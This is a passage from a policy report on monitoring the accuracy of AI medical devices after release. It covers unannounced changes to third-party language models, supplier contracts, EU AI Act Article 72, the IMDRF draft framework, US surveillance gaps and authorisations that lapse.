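All of this assumes that the manufacturer knows about the change, but a company that builds a device on someone else's language model may not. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, lists declining performance after changes to third-party, general-purpose models among the risks in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (7 April 2026). Participants in the NIST workshops also described difficulty keeping up with vendors'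 rapid releases.

A PCCP is of limited use here because the FDA has to judge how a change could affect patients before authorising it. The manufacturer can describe a test that any replacement model must pass, but it cannot describe a change the supplier has yet to design.

The manufacturer's best protection is a contract that fixes an exact model version, requires the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it, and covers changes to the supplier's own filters and settings. The notice has to be long enough for validation. For the hospital's discharge letters, checking a random 400 from the new model takes about 40 hours of doctors' time, so 60 days would be ample, but a week would probably be too short. For a device that needs a clinical study, even six months may be too short. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the study ends, the manufacturer has to either use an unvalidated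 model or stop offering the product.

A manufacturer can also watch for changes that the supplier doesn't announce by running the same 200 test cases every night. A sudden difference in the length or wording of the answers suggests that something has changed, but is little help in judging whether the answers have become worse. If the error rate doubles from 3 to 6 percent, the expected number of wrong answers rises only from 6 to 12, and chance can easily hide a difference that small on any one night. The nightly test should therefore be used only to trigger a proper check.

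### Who has to monitor

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The effort must be proportionate to the risk. The Act also requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a serious risk, they must inform the provider and suspend their use of the system.

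The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. On either timetable, Article 72 does not yet bind the maker of the X-ray tool. The EU's separate medical device rules already require manufacturers to gather data on their products after sale, but those rules were not written with AI in mind.

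The IMDRF draft is broader, covering an AI device from planning to withdrawal. It recommends monitoring that allows a rapid response when performance declines, and warns that some risks, such as clinicians trusting a device too much, may develop over time and be missed in early testing. It is also weaker, because it is addressed to manufacturers and IMDRF describes it as neither regulation nor guidance, so each country can choose how much of it to adopt.

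The United States has no general rule that the maker of an AI medical device must keep measuring its accuracy. Manufacturers must investigate complaints, report serious harm and correct faults they find, and the FDA can order a surveillance study for certain higher-risk devices. A manufacturer can meet the general duties without learning that sensitivity has fallen, because complaints rarely reveal a missed finding. For driverless cars, by contrast, NHTSA handles defects after they appear, while a state such as California can restrict a company's permit. California's DMV acted six days after the Route 101 incident, without waiting for anyone to be hurt or for NHTSA to finish an investigation.

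Even where the law names someone, that party often lacks what it needs. Rao and colleagues list "Who monitors?" among the questions that remain open, and the obstacles they collected help to explain why:

- There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and the right measures differ from one use to the next.
- Developers, hosting companies and users each hold only part of the information, and privacy promises can stop them from sharing it.
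- The same system can respond differently to the same request, which makes a real change harder to recognise.
- Monitoring costs money and needs qualified staff, and human reviewers cannot keep pace with a rapid rollout.

How people interact with AI systems also came up more in the workshop than in the published papers, which suggests that research has neglected a problem practitioners see often. These findings come from discussions and a reading of the literature, so they show what experts worry about, not how common each obstacle is.

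Responsibilities for the X-ray tool can reasonably be divided according to what each party knows. The hospital can confirm cases and knows when it buys a scanner. The manufacturer understands the model and can compare results across hospitals. The manufacturer should therefore design and pay for the monitoring, the hospital should supply the confirmed cases, and either should be able to stop the tool. A contract can assign these responsibilities without waiting for a law.

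### Universal duties and authorisations that lapse

Device makers' opposition to universal monitoring duties has some merit. A program that measures the length of a bone poses much less danger than one that looks for strokes, so imposing the same duty on both would waste effort on the first. Manufacturers also often have no right to see what happened to patients after a scan, so they can't confirm their results without a hospital's help. A small company might struggle to afford the monitoring.

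These are good arguments for adjusting the duty to the risk and for requiring hospitals to share data, but much weaker ones for having no duty. Even a model that never changes needs monitoring, because a new scanner or guideline can halve its sensitivity.

Critics of the present system would go further and let an authorisation lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data by a deadline. This would give companies a reason to finish their studies after release, because a company that delayed would lose its sales. European regulators already do something similar with certain medicines. They grant a conditional authorisation for one year at a time and renew it only if the benefits still outweigh the risks, while the company completes the missing studies.

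A lapse also affects hospitals that did nothing wrong. If the X-ray tool loses its authorisation because its maker missed a deadline, urgent scans go back to waiting an hour. Regulators know this, so they may keep granting extensions, and companies may come to expect them. A lapse that first stops new sales and only later ends existing use would be a more credible threat. It would also give hospitals time to hire staff or find another product.

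The deadline should depend on the claim. Ten hospitals that each confirm one positive a day can confirm 100 in ten days, so six months is ample time to gather evidence of accuracy. Evidence that patients live longer could take years. An early deadline seems right for accuracy at least, because about 43 percent of the recalls in the study of 950 AI devices came within a year of clearance.
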